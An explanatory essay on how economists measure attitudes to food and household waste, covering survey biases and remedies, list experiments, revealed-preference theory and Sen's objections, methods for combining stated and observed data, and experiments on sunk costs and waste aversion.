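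The model in *Good girl–bad boy* (Halvorsen, 2010) centres on the possibility that people report good behaviour because they behave well. In the model, a household makes an effort *g* for the environment and reports an effort *R*. People care about consumption, the state of the environment, other people's respect and their self-respect. Other people's respect depends on *R*, since they see only the report. Self-respect depends partly on other people's respect, partly on *g*, and partly on the gap *g* − *R*, because most people dislike lying.

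A respondent who wants approval therefore raises *R* until the discomfort of exaggerating a little more outweighs the extra respect. Suppose a household finishes the leftovers from five dinners in ten. A mother who wants to seem a good citizen might say seven. If she can't bear to lie, she will say five, and if she thinks boasting is vulgar, she may say four. Her teenage son, who enjoys annoying moralisers, might say two.

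But norms also affect *g*. If using up leftovers makes the mother feel that she has done right, she will use up more of them, and her high answer may be accurate. Protest answers may be accurate too. Someone who refuses in a survey to pay for a scraps collection because he finds the scheme preachy may refuse just as firmly when the bill arrives, yet researchers often delete such answers as invalid. Halvorsen argues that an answer shaped by a norm is biased only if the norm affects the answer and the conduct differently. The model suits a questionnaire better than a dinner table, where other people can see *g*.

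Halvorsen looked for misreporting in a 2008 survey of 10,251 people in ten countries by comparing what respondents said they had done with what they said they would do. Halvorsen assumed that people find it easier to exaggerate about the future, because the exaggeration can pass as a statement of intent. Some answers diverged in each direction and the differences seemed to balance out, so Halvorsen expected little bias in the averages. This is weak reassurance, because a household that exaggerates its past and future equally shows no gap between them, and one that sincerely resolves to do better looks as if it were misreporting.

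### Changing what is at stake

Anonymity is the simplest remedy for social desirability bias, but it is incomplete. In Halvorsen's terms, it removes concern for the respect of others but leaves self-respect, so a person who likes to think of herself as thrifty can still give answers that flatter her. Zhu and colleagues likewise assume that people avoid embarrassing answers even in anonymous surveys.

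A more drastic remedy is to make people pay, and researchers have devised ways to do this that give people no reason to misstate what a good is worth to them. One is the lottery that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964. Suppose a box that keeps vegetables fresh is worth €6 to you. You write down the most you would pay, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than your figure, you must buy the box at that price. Otherwise, you can't buy it. Your best answer is €6, because writing €9 to look keen might oblige you to pay €7 for the box, and writing €3 to look shrewd might make you miss the chance to buy it for €4.

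Researchers can similarly make a choice experiment real by picking one of each person's choices at random and carrying it out. All such methods need a finished product to sell, which rules out a cleaner river or next year's packaging. *Real payment priming to reduce potential hypothetical bias* (2022) may offer a partial solution. It reports that people who had first faced a real payment for one good gave lower hypothetical values for another.

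When a good can't be sold, researchers can try to give people's answers real consequences. Imagine that a council asks residents to vote on a food-scraps collection that would cost every household €20 a year in tax, and promises to take the result into account. You want the proposal to pass if the service is worth €30 a year to you and to fail if it is worth €10, so you have no reason to lie in either case. If contributions were voluntary, you might say yes to get the service started and then let your neighbours pay. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) explain that a single yes-or-no question gives people reason to answer truthfully only when payment is compulsory and the survey has consequences. They also stress that the format's main drawback is how little information each person's answer provides, which can make the estimates imprecise and unreliable.

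A "cheap talk" script tells respondents before the questions that people tend to overstate what they would pay, and asks them to answer as if the money were real. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined twelve tests of such scripts in detail. Three found that the script worked, and four had mixed results. Some of the successes are doubtful. In one, on chicken and beef, shoppers who read the script gave lower values than shoppers who didn't, but nobody paid, so the lower values may have been too low. A study of apples did include a group that made real purchases. The script significantly reduced the stated value of only one feature in that study, and didn't remove the bias.

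Another remedy is to ask people who say yes how sure they are. Suppose 60 people in 100 agree to pay €10, but only 40 really would. Counting only those who rate their certainty at 8 out of 10 or higher might leave 42, which is close, while a cut-off of 9 might leave 30, which is too few. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found strong evidence across studies that the method can remove the bias completely or overcorrect it. The right cut-off is hard to choose because it depends on how many people would really pay, which is what the survey was meant to find out.

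In the data of Atozou and colleagues, the average ratio of stated to real payments was 1.42 with a remedy and 2.52 without, though researchers who use remedies may also run better surveys in other ways. In a 2018 review, Penn and Hu credited cheap talk, stressing the survey's consequences and certainty questions with reducing the bias. Direct comparisons with real payment are less encouraging. Penn, Hu and Ye (2024), in *Efficacy of hypothetical bias mitigation techniques*, offered containers for recycling batteries to people in the United States and China. Neither cheap talk nor stressing the survey's consequences reduced the bias in either country, and certainty questions could overcorrect it, especially in China. Penn, Jiang and Hu (2025), in *The Efficacy of Seven Hypothetical Bias Mitigation Methods*, tried an oath, cheap talk and five other remedies. Only the certainty question eliminated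 the bias, though making one option the default helped somewhat. I am inclined to think that urging people to answer truthfully does little to reduce the bias.

### Hiding the answer in a list

Some researchers let people admit something without anyone knowing that they did. They may ask respondents about other people instead of themselves, since answers about oneself and about a friend can differ. Or they may use a list experiment, in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones.

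In an invented example, a researcher randomly splits 1,000 people into two equal groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and reports that 2.1 are true on average. The other sees the same four plus "I often throw away edible food", and reports an average of 2.6. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so the difference of 0.5 must come from the extra statement, which means an estimated 50% of people often throw away edible food. If only 30% admit it when an interviewer asks directly, about 20% seem to be hiding it.

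The estimate is imprecise because the answers also vary with who owns a bicycle. If the standard deviation of the counts is 1 in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.063. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 38% to 62%. A direct question put to 500 people would give 30%, plus or minus four points. The list experiment would need about 9,500 people to match that precision.

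Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much people hide. *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) pooled three decades of list experiments, mostly on political topics, and found that the bias was often under 10 percentage points and sometimes negligible. A bias of that size would be hard to detect with the invented survey. Blair and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. With the sample sizes above, the direct question would typically be closer to the truth whenever fewer than about 6% of people were hiding something, even though the list experiment is right on average.

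The method also relies on people counting honestly. Someone for whom all five statements are true reveals this by answering "five", so she may say "four" instead. Researchers therefore try to choose harmless statements that rarely all apply to the same person. The method estimates the share of a group that throws food away, so it can't identify which households do. Secrecy also doesn't help when people don't realise they have anything to admit. A father who has never noticed how much bread he throws out, or who no longer considers yesterday's rice edible, will leave the statement about throwing food away out of his count.

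## What does behaviour reveal, and what does it leave open?

A father who has never noticed how much bread he throws out can't report it in a survey, but a researcher can find it in his shopping receipts and his bin. To infer his values from that evidence, the researcher has to assume something about how he chooses. Economists usually assume at least that his choices are consistent.

### Purchases that fit a ranking

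Samuelson required that somebody who chooses A when B is available should choose B only when A is unavailable. This is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. For purchases, "available" means affordable, so a shopper who buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more should buy B only when A costs more than B.

Suppose a shopper buys only tins of beans and bags of salad, and their prices swap from one week to the next.

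| | Price of a tin | Price of a bag of salad | Cost of 4 tins and 8 bags | Cost of 8 tins and 4 bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | €1 | €2 | €20 (bought) | €16 |
| Week 2 | €2 | €1 | €16 | €20 (bought) |

In week 1 she bought the basket with more salad, although the one with more beans was €4 cheaper, so if a ranking explains her purchase, she ranks the salad basket higher. In week 2 she bought the basket with more beans, even though the salad basket was now €4 cheaper. No single ranking on which more food is better than less can explain both purchases. If she had bought each basket in the other week, she would have taken home the same 12 tins and 12 bags over the fortnight for €32 instead of €40, so she was also wasteful in the sense of overspending.

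But she may not be confused. Perhaps visitors who love salad came in week 1, and the weather turned cold in week 2. The axiom assumes that her ranking stayed the same, which we can't confirm from the receipts.

Passing the test may also mean little, because some combinations of prices and budgets make it impossible to fail. If prices stay the same and she spends her whole budget as it rises from €20 one week to €30 the next, she can't violate the axiom, because she couldn't have afforded the second week's basket in the first week.

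With three baskets, someone can choose A over B, B over C and C over A without any pair of choices breaking the weak axiom. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, recounts how Houthakker added the restrictions that rule out such cycles in 1950. In 1967 Afriat showed how to use a finite list of purchases to construct a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to higher-ranked baskets. Economists fit such functions to observed choices and use them to predict choices they haven't observed.

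Consistent purchases therefore prove that some ranking fits them, but not that the shopper has this ranking in mind or that it serves her interests. A family that buys the same spinach every week at the same price and bins half of it passes the test. So does a man who buys whatever his mother puts on the list, if her choices are consistent.

### One pot, two opposite conclusions

Beck argues that we can't infer preferences from choices without knowing what people believe. In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, a man called Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste because he thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will be bad at predicting what he chooses to eat next.

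The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose a cook doesn't know how many portions her guests will eat. Let *s* be the harm to her from each portion she is short, in embarrassment and hungry guests, and *w* the harm from each portion left over, in money and guilt. Let F(*q*) be her estimate of the probability that the guests will eat no more than *q* portions.

If she cooks slightly more than *q*, the extra food prevents a shortage with probability 1 − F(*q*) and becomes leftovers with probability F(*q*). At the best quantity, the expected gain from extra food, *s*(1 − F(*q*)), equals the expected loss, *w*F(*q*), so F(*q*) = *s*/(*s* + *w*).

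Now suppose she cooks 9 portions. Whether this shows that she minds leftovers more than running short depends on how many portions she thinks will be needed. If she thinks any amount from 6 to 10 is equally likely to be needed, then F(9) = 3/4, so *s* = 3*w*, and she minds running short three times as much as leftovers. If she thinks any amount from 8 to 12 is equally likely, then F(9) = 1/4, so *w* = 3*s*, and she minds leftovers three times as much as running short.

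The amount of leftovers doesn't show whether a cook knowingly made extra or overestimated her guests' appetites. Suppose guests eat between 6 and 10 portions. If she cooks 9, a little over one portion is left on average. If she hates leftovers and had overestimated how much her guests would eat, correct information would lead her to cook 7 portions, and the average leftovers would fall to an eighth of a portion. If she already knew how much they eat, the information would change nothing. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by telling cooks how much guests usually eat, or by asking them beforehand how much they expect guests to eat.

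Even then, the amount cooked would reveal only the ratio of *s* to *w*. A cook who worries a lot about both hungry guests and leftovers makes the same amount as one who barely cares about either, if the ratio is the same. The amount also doesn't show whether *s* reflects concern for the guests or fear of what they will say.

Beshears and colleagues point out that a household that saves little for retirement may care little about its future, or may care a lot and underestimate its future medical bills. At the time, official projections had American health spending growing by 7.2% a year, which many households probably didn't know. Computer scientists have proved more generally that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

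### Five reasons to distrust a choice

False beliefs are only one reason choices may not reflect a person's normative preferences. Beshears and colleagues identify five features of a situation that make a mismatch more likely, and illustrate them mostly with evidence from 2008 or earlier on saving in the United States.

Behaviour reveals less about preferences when people choose passively, by accepting a default that somebody else has set. Four companies changed the default for their retirement plans. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired, although three of the companies added generous contributions. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. If the employees hired before and after the change were alike, membership depended on the default for half or more of them, so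 it reveals little about how much those employees wanted to save. Similarly, a family that buys the standard bag of salad because the shop stocks no other size reveals little about how much salad it wants.

Complexity also makes choices less informative about what people want. People put off hard decisions, avoid complicated options and misjudge the ones they do choose. Participation in retirement plans was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten funds that employers added to the menu. When two other firms let non-members join with one preselected contribution and mix of investments, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, even though all the old options remained.

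People with limited personal experience have had little chance to discover what suits them. Someone who burns rice finds out the same day, but a worker who saves too little may not find out until 65. Other people's misfortunes are a weak substitute for personal experience. When Enron and two other companies went bankrupt, their employees lost retirement savings held in company shares, yet workers elsewhere did little to reduce their holdings in their own employers.

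Marketing by third parties can make people pay more for the same thing. Funds that track the S&P 500 share index are nearly identical, yet the most expensive charge about ten times as much as the cheapest, and better customer service doesn't explain the difference. Beshears and his co-authors are less sure how to interpret the behaviour of people who prefer the taste of Pepsi in blind tests but buy Coke, since the brand may add to the pleasure. A household that buys three lettuces because of a special offer might also enjoy the bargain, even if it eats only two.

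The fifth feature is a delay between effort and benefit. Suppose that turning wilting vegetables into soup takes 4 units of effort on Wednesday and brings 6 units of benefit on Thursday. A person with a strong present bias counts everything after today at half its value. On Sunday she plans to make the soup, because half of 6 minus half of 4 is 1. On Wednesday the effort counts in full while the benefit still counts half, which gives 3 − 4 = −1, so she throws the vegetables away. Her plan and her action reveal opposite preferences, and we can't tell from either one which preference is in her interest.

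Even a steady preference for the present may not deserve respect. Household saving implies that people discount the future by about 5% a year. A long line of economists has argued that only the risk of dying justifies valuing one's later well-being less, and that risk was about 0.2% a year for a 40-year-old American.

### Six ways to find out more

Beshears and his co-authors still see some use in studying choices. They propose six ways of learning about normative preferences and consider none of them sufficient alone.

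| Approach | What the researcher relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Structural estimation | A model of both preferences and mistakes, with a rule for which parts count as the person's interests | It is costly, and the answer may be wrong if the model is |
| Active decisions | Choices that people must make without a default | They remove inertia but not confusion |
| Asymptotic choice | What people choose after long experience | It requires stable conditions and feedback |
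| Aggregated choices | The average of many people's choices | People may all err in the same direction, and the average hides real differences |
| Self-reports | What people say they want | People may say it to make an impression |
| Informed preferences | Expert advice and the choices of trained people | Experts may have conflicts of interest, and "education" may be marketing |

The calculation about the cook is a small structural model. A researcher who knows that the cook expects her guests to eat 8 to 12 portions can infer that *w* = 3*s*, and then work out that she would be better off cooking 7 if they really eat 6 to 10. If she also made a large amount because her only pan is large, both the model and the advice would be wrong.

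One firm told new employees that they had to choose within 30 days whether to join its retirement plan. About 95% made a choice, some after repeated reminders. Enrolment was higher than when employees have to opt in and lower than when they are enrolled automatically, though slightly closer to the latter. This suggests that many people who never sign up are putting off the decision rather than declining.

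At one company, two-thirds of employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to increase their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Beshears and his co-authors want a theory that explains both what people say and what they do. They also suggest asking people how confident they are in their choices, because buyers of cheap index funds were more confident than buyers of expensive ones.

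Credit card fees show why experience matters when inferring preferences from behaviour. New cardholders paid about four times as much in fees as people who had held their cards for at least four years. After a customer paid a fee, such as one for a late payment, the chance of paying it again the next month fell by a third. The fees new customers paid were therefore mostly not evidence that they were happy to pay $30 to settle a bill late.

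By the same reasoning, we might give more weight to the habits of people who have run a kitchen for decades. Waste falls with age, which fits the idea that people learn to plan. But older people grew up with different norms about leftovers, so their habits may partly reflect their upbringing.

Brief lessons are a poor substitute for experience. A two-page survey that explained an employer's matching contributions didn't lead employees outside the retirement plan to join. Those over 59½ were turning down free money, since they could withdraw it without penalty. Beshears and his co-authors conclude that governments should offer advice only when several of the six measures agree, and should leave people free to ignore it.

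### The last apple

All six approaches look for a person's interests behind their choices. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that people don't always have their own interests in mind when they choose. In a passage quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), he argued that people may balance several concerns when they choose, and that their own welfare may be just one of these.

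In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen contrasted sympathy with commitment. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, explain how both differ from narrow self-interest. Suppose three people each take a spare loaf to a neighbour. The first hopes for a favour in return, which is self-interest. The second enjoys the neighbour's pleasure, which is sympathy, because the neighbour's welfare affects her own. The third would rather stay at home and gets no pleasure from going, but thinks somebody ought to eat the bread. He acts from commitment, which has nothing to do with his own welfare, however broadly we define it. All three do the same thing, so an observer can't tell their motives from their behaviour alone.

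Economists can account for sympathy fairly easily by letting one person's welfare depend on another's. Commitment is harder, because it breaks the link between what people choose and what makes them better off.

Politeness can also lead people to violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes Sen's example of a guest who can take the last apple on the table or have none. She politely has none, but would have taken one if there had been two. Her choice between an apple and no apple reverses when a second apple is added, although her liking for apples hasn't changed and she isn't confused. If all the other guests are equally polite, the host may throw the apple away, and a researcher who finds it in the bin might conclude that nobody wanted it.

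Sen's objection matters for studies of waste because people can follow the same norm for different reasons. At a family dinner, a brother might clear his plate because his relatives expect it, while his sister clears hers because she believes she should. An observer couldn't tell their reasons from the empty plates.

Sen proposed replacing a single ranking of options with a richer structure that includes metarankings, or rankings of rankings. A man might rank a fresh meal above yesterday's stew but wish he ranked the stew higher. If he cooks the fresh meal, his choice reveals how he ranks the meals but not his wish to rank them differently.

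Sen later went further and argued that a committed person's choices may not even reflect their own goals. Peter and Schmid describe two philosophers who agree that economists have neglected commitment but think rational choice theory can accommodate it. Philip Pettit does this by distinguishing two kinds of desire, and Hausman by treating commitments as one influence on a person's all-things-considered ranking of options.

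On Hausman's view, the guest prefers to leave the last apple. This rescues the theory but makes "prefer" less informative, because we can know that she prefers to leave the apple without knowing whether she would have enjoyed it or whether she thinks the rule about last apples is a good one. Schmid, by contrast, defends Sen's claim about goals by appealing to goals that people share. The guest may be acting on an aim she shares with the whole table, which is to have a pleasant evening.

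### Is it enough to predict what people do?

Many economists don't need to know why the guest left the apple, as long as they can predict whether she will leave the next one. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend this position by arguing that economic models were designed only to explain choices, so other kinds of evidence can neither confirm nor refute them. On the strictest version of this view, a preference is only a pattern in what someone chooses.

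Its defenders can answer the apple example by describing the options more precisely. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, so the guest can consistently decline the last apple but take one when there are two. But if we can redescribe options however we like, the axiom no longer rules anything out. Beans in week 1 and beans in week 2 could count as different goods, which would make the shopper who wasted €8 consistent too.

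Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need to know something about people's beliefs to describe their options, but argues that economists can still treat preferences as patterns in behaviour. As Beck summarises her account, the description of an option should fit what the person believes about it and include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the choice. A description of a shopper's options should therefore include the number of apples, but should mention the week only if it would change what the shopper buys.

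Beck replies that finding out which features would change someone's choice amounts to finding out what motivates them. If so, the defenders still rely on motives but call them something else. Guala takes a position between the two camps, treating preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many underlying causes.

Another objection is that a pattern can't explain itself. If "he prefers the vegetarian dish" only means that he chooses it, his preference can't cause his choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that explanations needn't cite causes. They can also unify many separate facts by bringing them under a few patterns. One utility function that fits a thousand shopping trips seems to explain something about them, even if it doesn't explain any single trip very well.

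Revealed preference predicts choices best when circumstances stay much the same. Beck illustrates this with another of Thoma's examples, a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before important meetings, to keep calm. If we observe her only on ordinary days, a function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every choice we have seen, but it wrongly predicts that she will drink coffee before an important meeting.

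A supermarket can probably forecast next week's salad sales from last year's receipts without knowing why anyone buys salad. A council planning its town's first charge for each bag of rubbish will find the effect harder to predict, because what families threw away before the charge doesn't show why they did it. Those that throw food away because it costs them nothing may respond to the charge, while those that fear food poisoning may pay it and throw away just as much.

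### Putting answers and choices together

The council could ask people how they would respond to the charge and combine their answers with data on what they throw away now. Before combining them, it should check whether any disagreement between the answers and the data is real, because imprecise measurement can also make them appear to disagree.

Psychologists found an apparent conflict of this kind in 1971. People choosing between a bet with a good chance of a moderate prize and a bet with a small chance of a large one tend to pick the safer bet. Yet when they price each bet separately, they often price the riskier one higher. Many researchers concluded that people construct their preferences anew for each question rather than having stable ones.

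Noise could have a similar effect. Suppose 60 people in 100 slightly prefer the safer bet and 40 strongly prefer the riskier one. If everyone chooses accurately, 60 choose the safer bet. Pricing is harder, so the 60 might price the safer bet higher only 55% of the time, while the other 40 always price the riskier bet higher. Then only 33 people price the safer bet higher, although nobody's preference has changed.

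*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) examined 747 experiments. In roughly 70% to 80% of them, people seemed more cautious when choosing than when pricing, as earlier research had found. But once the researchers allowed for noise and for differences between people, 80% to 90% of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences. A stronger test linked each person's choices to their own valuations. With further assumptions about the noise, it rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments, but people were more cautious when choosing in only about half of the groups. So the conflict between the two measures is probably real in many cases, though less uniform than researchers had believed. Comparing average survey answers with average waste in people's bins is a similarly weak test, and it would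 be better to compare both measures for the same households.

Asking a yes-or-no question can also create a gap between what people say and what they do. In 1990 the economist Charles Manski recommended asking people how likely they are to do something, instead of whether they will. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they will use a coupon, and everyone says yes if they think they are more likely than not to use it. Each yes could then mean any chance from 50% to 100%, and each no any chance from 0% to 50%. Even if everyone is honest and judges their own chances correctly, the expected number of people who use the coupon could be anywhere from 30 to 80.

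Most methods for combining the two kinds of data rely on a strong assumption about how what people say relates to what they do, and Méango and colleagues describe several. Some methods limit how far the preferences behind people's answers can differ from those behind their choices. Others attribute the whole gap to mistaken information, which would fit the cook who misjudges her guests but not a respondent who wants to look good. Another assumes that a change in circumstances affects what people do only by changing what they say they prefer. If the council's charge made people waste less out of habit, without changing their stated preferences, this method would miss the effect. Most of the methods also require matched data, meaning answers and choices from the same people.

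In 2025, Méango and his co-authors proposed an approach that uses people's answers only to sort them into types, so the answers don't have to be close to what people do. The researcher then compares the actual choices of people of the same type in different circumstances.

In an invented example, half of 100 households are busy and half are unhurried, but the researcher can't see which are which. The researcher wants to find out how much buying salad in large packs increases the chance that a household throws some of it away.

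| | Buy the large pack | Of these, throw salad away | Buy the small pack | Of these, throw salad away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 busy households | 40 | 32 (80%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| 50 unhurried households | 10 | 4 (40%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| All households | 50 | 36 (72%) | 50 | 14 (28%) |

Among households of the same type, large packs add 20 percentage points to waste. A comparison that ignores household type gives 44, because busy households, which waste more anyway, tend to buy large packs.

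Now suppose that a survey asks each household how likely it would be to throw salad away if it bought the large pack. Busy households say 30% and unhurried ones say 10%. Both answers are far too low, but they differ, so the researcher can use them to separate the two types. Averaging over the types gives 60% for the large pack and 40% for the small one, and so recovers the true effect of 20 points. In the paper's notation,

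μ(*x*) = ∫ E[*D* | *X* = *x*, **P** = **p**] d*F*(**p**),

where *D* is 1 if a household throws salad away and 0 if not, *X* is the size of its pack, **P** is its survey answers and *F* is the distribution of those answers among all households. The quantity μ(*x*) is the share that would throw salad away if everyone had pack *x*.

The approach still assumes that the traits affecting both a household's choice of pack and its waste also shape its answers, and that different types of household answer differently. Some households of each type must also buy each size of pack. If every busy household bought the large pack, the data couldn't show what busy households do with small ones.

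Researchers often have unmatched data, with answers from one sample and behaviour from another. Sometimes this is deliberate, because asking people about their waste may change how much they waste. In the example, a researcher with unmatched data would know that 36 of the 50 households with large packs threw salad away, but not which ones. They could be 36 busy households and no unhurried ones, or 26 busy and all 10 unhurried. The share that would waste salad if every household had the large pack could therefore be anywhere from 45% to 82.5%. The same reasoning gives 17.5% to 55% for the small pack, so large packs might reduce the share by up to 10 points or increase it by up to 65.

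Extra assumptions can narrow such a range. If households that state a higher chance of wasting salad are at least as likely to waste it as others with the same pack, the upper limit falls from 65 points to 44. The lower limit doesn't change, so in this example the researcher still couldn't be sure that large packs increase waste.

Méango and his co-authors applied their approach to American workers. A 2016 survey asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and how likely if it was poor. In 2018 it recorded their actual health and employment. According to people's answers, poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect in their actual choices was smaller, and the estimates that combined answers and choices were close to this smaller effect. If the approach's assumptions hold, people exaggerated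 how they would react to poor health, and this distorted the results more than unmeasured differences between healthy and unhealthy people did.

The approach is much weaker when answers are vague. If respondents only pick a range, such as 20% to 40%, different types of people can give the same answer. Even matched data then do little to narrow the possible effects, unless the researcher makes further assumptions or everyone in the same circumstances who gives the same answer also acts the same way.

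Social desirability bias can lower everybody's answers without doing harm, as long as it doesn't make different people answer alike. The paper's example of the harmful kind is someone with little taste for work who answers like a keen worker to look good. If the busy households were ashamed of their waste and said 10%, as the unhurried ones do, the researcher would see only one type of household and would again overestimate the effect of large packs at 44 points.

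## Why do people avoid looking wasteful, even at a cost?

Shame about waste can change what people do as well as what they tell researchers. Suppose a family has a cheap fresh loaf and a €30 piece of fish, and would prefer the bread for supper. They eat the fish because it was expensive, and the bread goes stale. Anyone who found the bread in the bin would conclude that the family prefers fish. Psychologists use the term waste aversion for a reluctance to spend more than necessary or to leave something paid for unused. If waste aversion affects choices, then choices reflect more than people's tastes.

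### Theatre tickets and frozen dinners

The classic evidence concerns sunk costs, which are money, time or effort that people have already spent and can't get back. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, describe two friends with tickets to a football game on the night of a blizzard. One won his ticket in a radio contest and decides to stay at home. The other paid $12 for his and wants to go to avoid wasting the money, although it is gone either way. Arkes and Blumer argue that people find it hard to write off sunk costs because doing so would look wasteful.

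Arkes and Blumer tested the effect of sunk costs at Ohio University's theatre. The first 60 people who asked for a season ticket were randomly charged the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8, which the ticket seller explained as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer left out six people who were buying as couples and counted the ticket stubs of the rest. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups didn't differ significantly.

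Because prices were assigned at random, the three groups should have liked theatre about equally. An economist who saw only the ticket stubs would have inferred that the full-price group liked it more.

However, the evidence is thin. Only 54 people remained in the experiment, and the differences are significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. The $7 discount also reduced attendance no more than the $2 discount did, which is odd if attendance depends on the amount spent. Perhaps any discount made buyers suspect that the plays were not very good.

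Arkes and Blumer also used a questionnaire that asked students to imagine they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and then noticed that both trips were on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. The money spent may not explain this, because in another version a radio station gave the trip away as a prize, and 44 of 86 students still chose the one worth $100. Many students may have been reluctant to pass up the more expensive trip, or doubted that the cheaper one would be better.

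In another questionnaire, closer to household waste, 89 students imagined buying a frozen dinner on sale for $3, then inviting a friend over and having to pay $5 for a second, identical dinner. After they heat both, the friend cancels, and they must eat one and throw the other away. Most students had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only two the $3 one. Throwing away the $5 dinner presumably seemed more wasteful, though they would have spent $8 either way. Someone who found the $3 dinner in the bin might wrongly conclude that it tasted worse.

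### Three scenarios from 1996

Arkes later wrote three scenarios about waste itself. The first continues the story of the man who buys two $5 cinema tickets instead of a pack of three for $12. This man, Mr Munn, can go only on Mondays. Mr Fry can go only on Fridays, when the pack isn't available, and also buys two single tickets. The cinema then adds a third film that interests both men. Each would have to pay $5 to see it, but if Munn had bought the pack, all three films would have cost him only $2 more than he paid for two. Of 48 students, 71% thought Munn was less likely than Fry to go.

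In the second scenario, last year's tax program is useless and replacing it costs $50. One group read that this was a sale price, down from $80. The other read that the new package cost $80 but the company would give them $30 for the old program. In the third scenario, a company has nearly finished developing a tent when a rival launches a better and cheaper one. If the company gives up, it can sell the cloth for $5,000, either as scrap or to a roofer who would use it as a tarpaulin.

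In 2025 Zhu and Feldman published their replication, in which 659 Americans answered all three scenarios online, with prices doubled to allow for inflation.

| Scenario | Answers compared | Original | Replication | Effect size, original and replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | Fry is more likely to go | 71% | 37% | *h* = 0.43 and 0.26 |
| Tax program | Would buy: sale or rebate | 12% or 38% | 61% or 65% | *w* = 0.27 and 0.03 |
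| Tent | Would finish it: scrap or roofer | 88% or 66% | 70% or 60% | *w* = 0.23 and 0.09 |

The effect size *w* measures how strongly people's answers depend on which version they read, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). By convention, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. In the replication, *w* was 0.09 for the tent question, where ten more people in every hundred said they would finish the tent if the cloth would otherwise become scrap. It was 0.03 for the tax program question, where the difference was four in a hundred and could easily be chance.

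The cinema's *h* measures the gap between two percentages *p*₁ and *p*₂, on a scale that gives more weight to gaps near 0% and 100%:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂.

On this effect-size scale, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Both published figures match a comparison with 50%, which is misleading because the original result of 71% was above half while the replication's 37% was below it. The replication's 0.26 is therefore not a weaker version of the same effect.

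The replication still supports Arkes, because only 8% of participants thought Munn was more likely to go than Fry. But 55% saw no difference. Participants rated avoiding waste as the least important of four reasons for their answer, and consistency with past behaviour as the most important. Zhu and Feldman suggest that participants may have taken Munn's refusal of the pack as a decision to be careful with money. One participant pointed out that "waste" can mean physical rubbish, which going to the cinema doesn't produce.

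In the tent scenario, people rated avoiding waste as a leading reason to finish the tent, about as important as getting value for money. Yet 60% would finish it even if the roofer could use the cloth, so what happens to the cloth explains only a little of why people would carry on.

The tax scenario is a poor test of waste aversion, because participants didn't find buying the new package significantly more wasteful without the rebate than with it. They may also be more used to software that quickly goes out of date than people were in 1996.

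### Hoping that a job takes longer

Zultan and colleagues asked whether people would prefer an outcome that was worse in one respect and no better in any other, if it kept them from feeling that they had wasted money.

In their first study, 137 students read about a man who either wants whiter teeth or is moving house. In the teeth version, the dentist charges 400 shekels a session, or 2,200 for as many sessions as the treatment takes, and the man pays the 2,200. He might need five sessions, which would have cost 2,000 individually, or six, which would have cost 2,400. Either way he has spent 2,200 and has white teeth, so the sixth session gains him nothing except the knowledge that he chose the right deal. Still, 74% of the students thought he would prefer to need six. When the scenario didn't mention paying by the session, 41% thought so.

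In the other scenario, the man has hired a van for the day. If he had turned down an hourly rate, 55% of people thought he would rather take seven and a half hours than seven, compared with 14% if there had been no hourly rate. Across both scenarios, 64% predicted he would prefer the longer job if he had turned down a deal that could have been cheaper, compared with 27% otherwise.

The second study asked 302 people about themselves or a friend. In one scenario, a flat-hunter buys 20 sessions on a listings site for 180 shekels instead of 10 for 100. If the perfect flat turns up in the tenth session, the cheaper subscription would have been enough, but if it turns up in the eleventh, the flat-hunter has to visit one more flat but hasn't overspent. The other scenario, about laser hair removal, had the same structure. This table shows how many people chose the longer search or treatment.

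| Question | No cheaper deal | Cheaper deal turned down | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would make you happier? | 11% | 37% | 25% |
| What would make your friend happier? | 18% | 60% | 40% |
| What would you wish for yourself? | 6% | 25% | 15% |
| What would you wish for your friend? | 8% | 22% | 14% |

The wording matters a good deal. When people are asked about happiness, they predict a feeling, which they needn't defend, whereas a wish is closer to an endorsement. Someone may expect to feel foolish if she finds a flat in the tenth session and still think it would be silly to wish for an eleventh.

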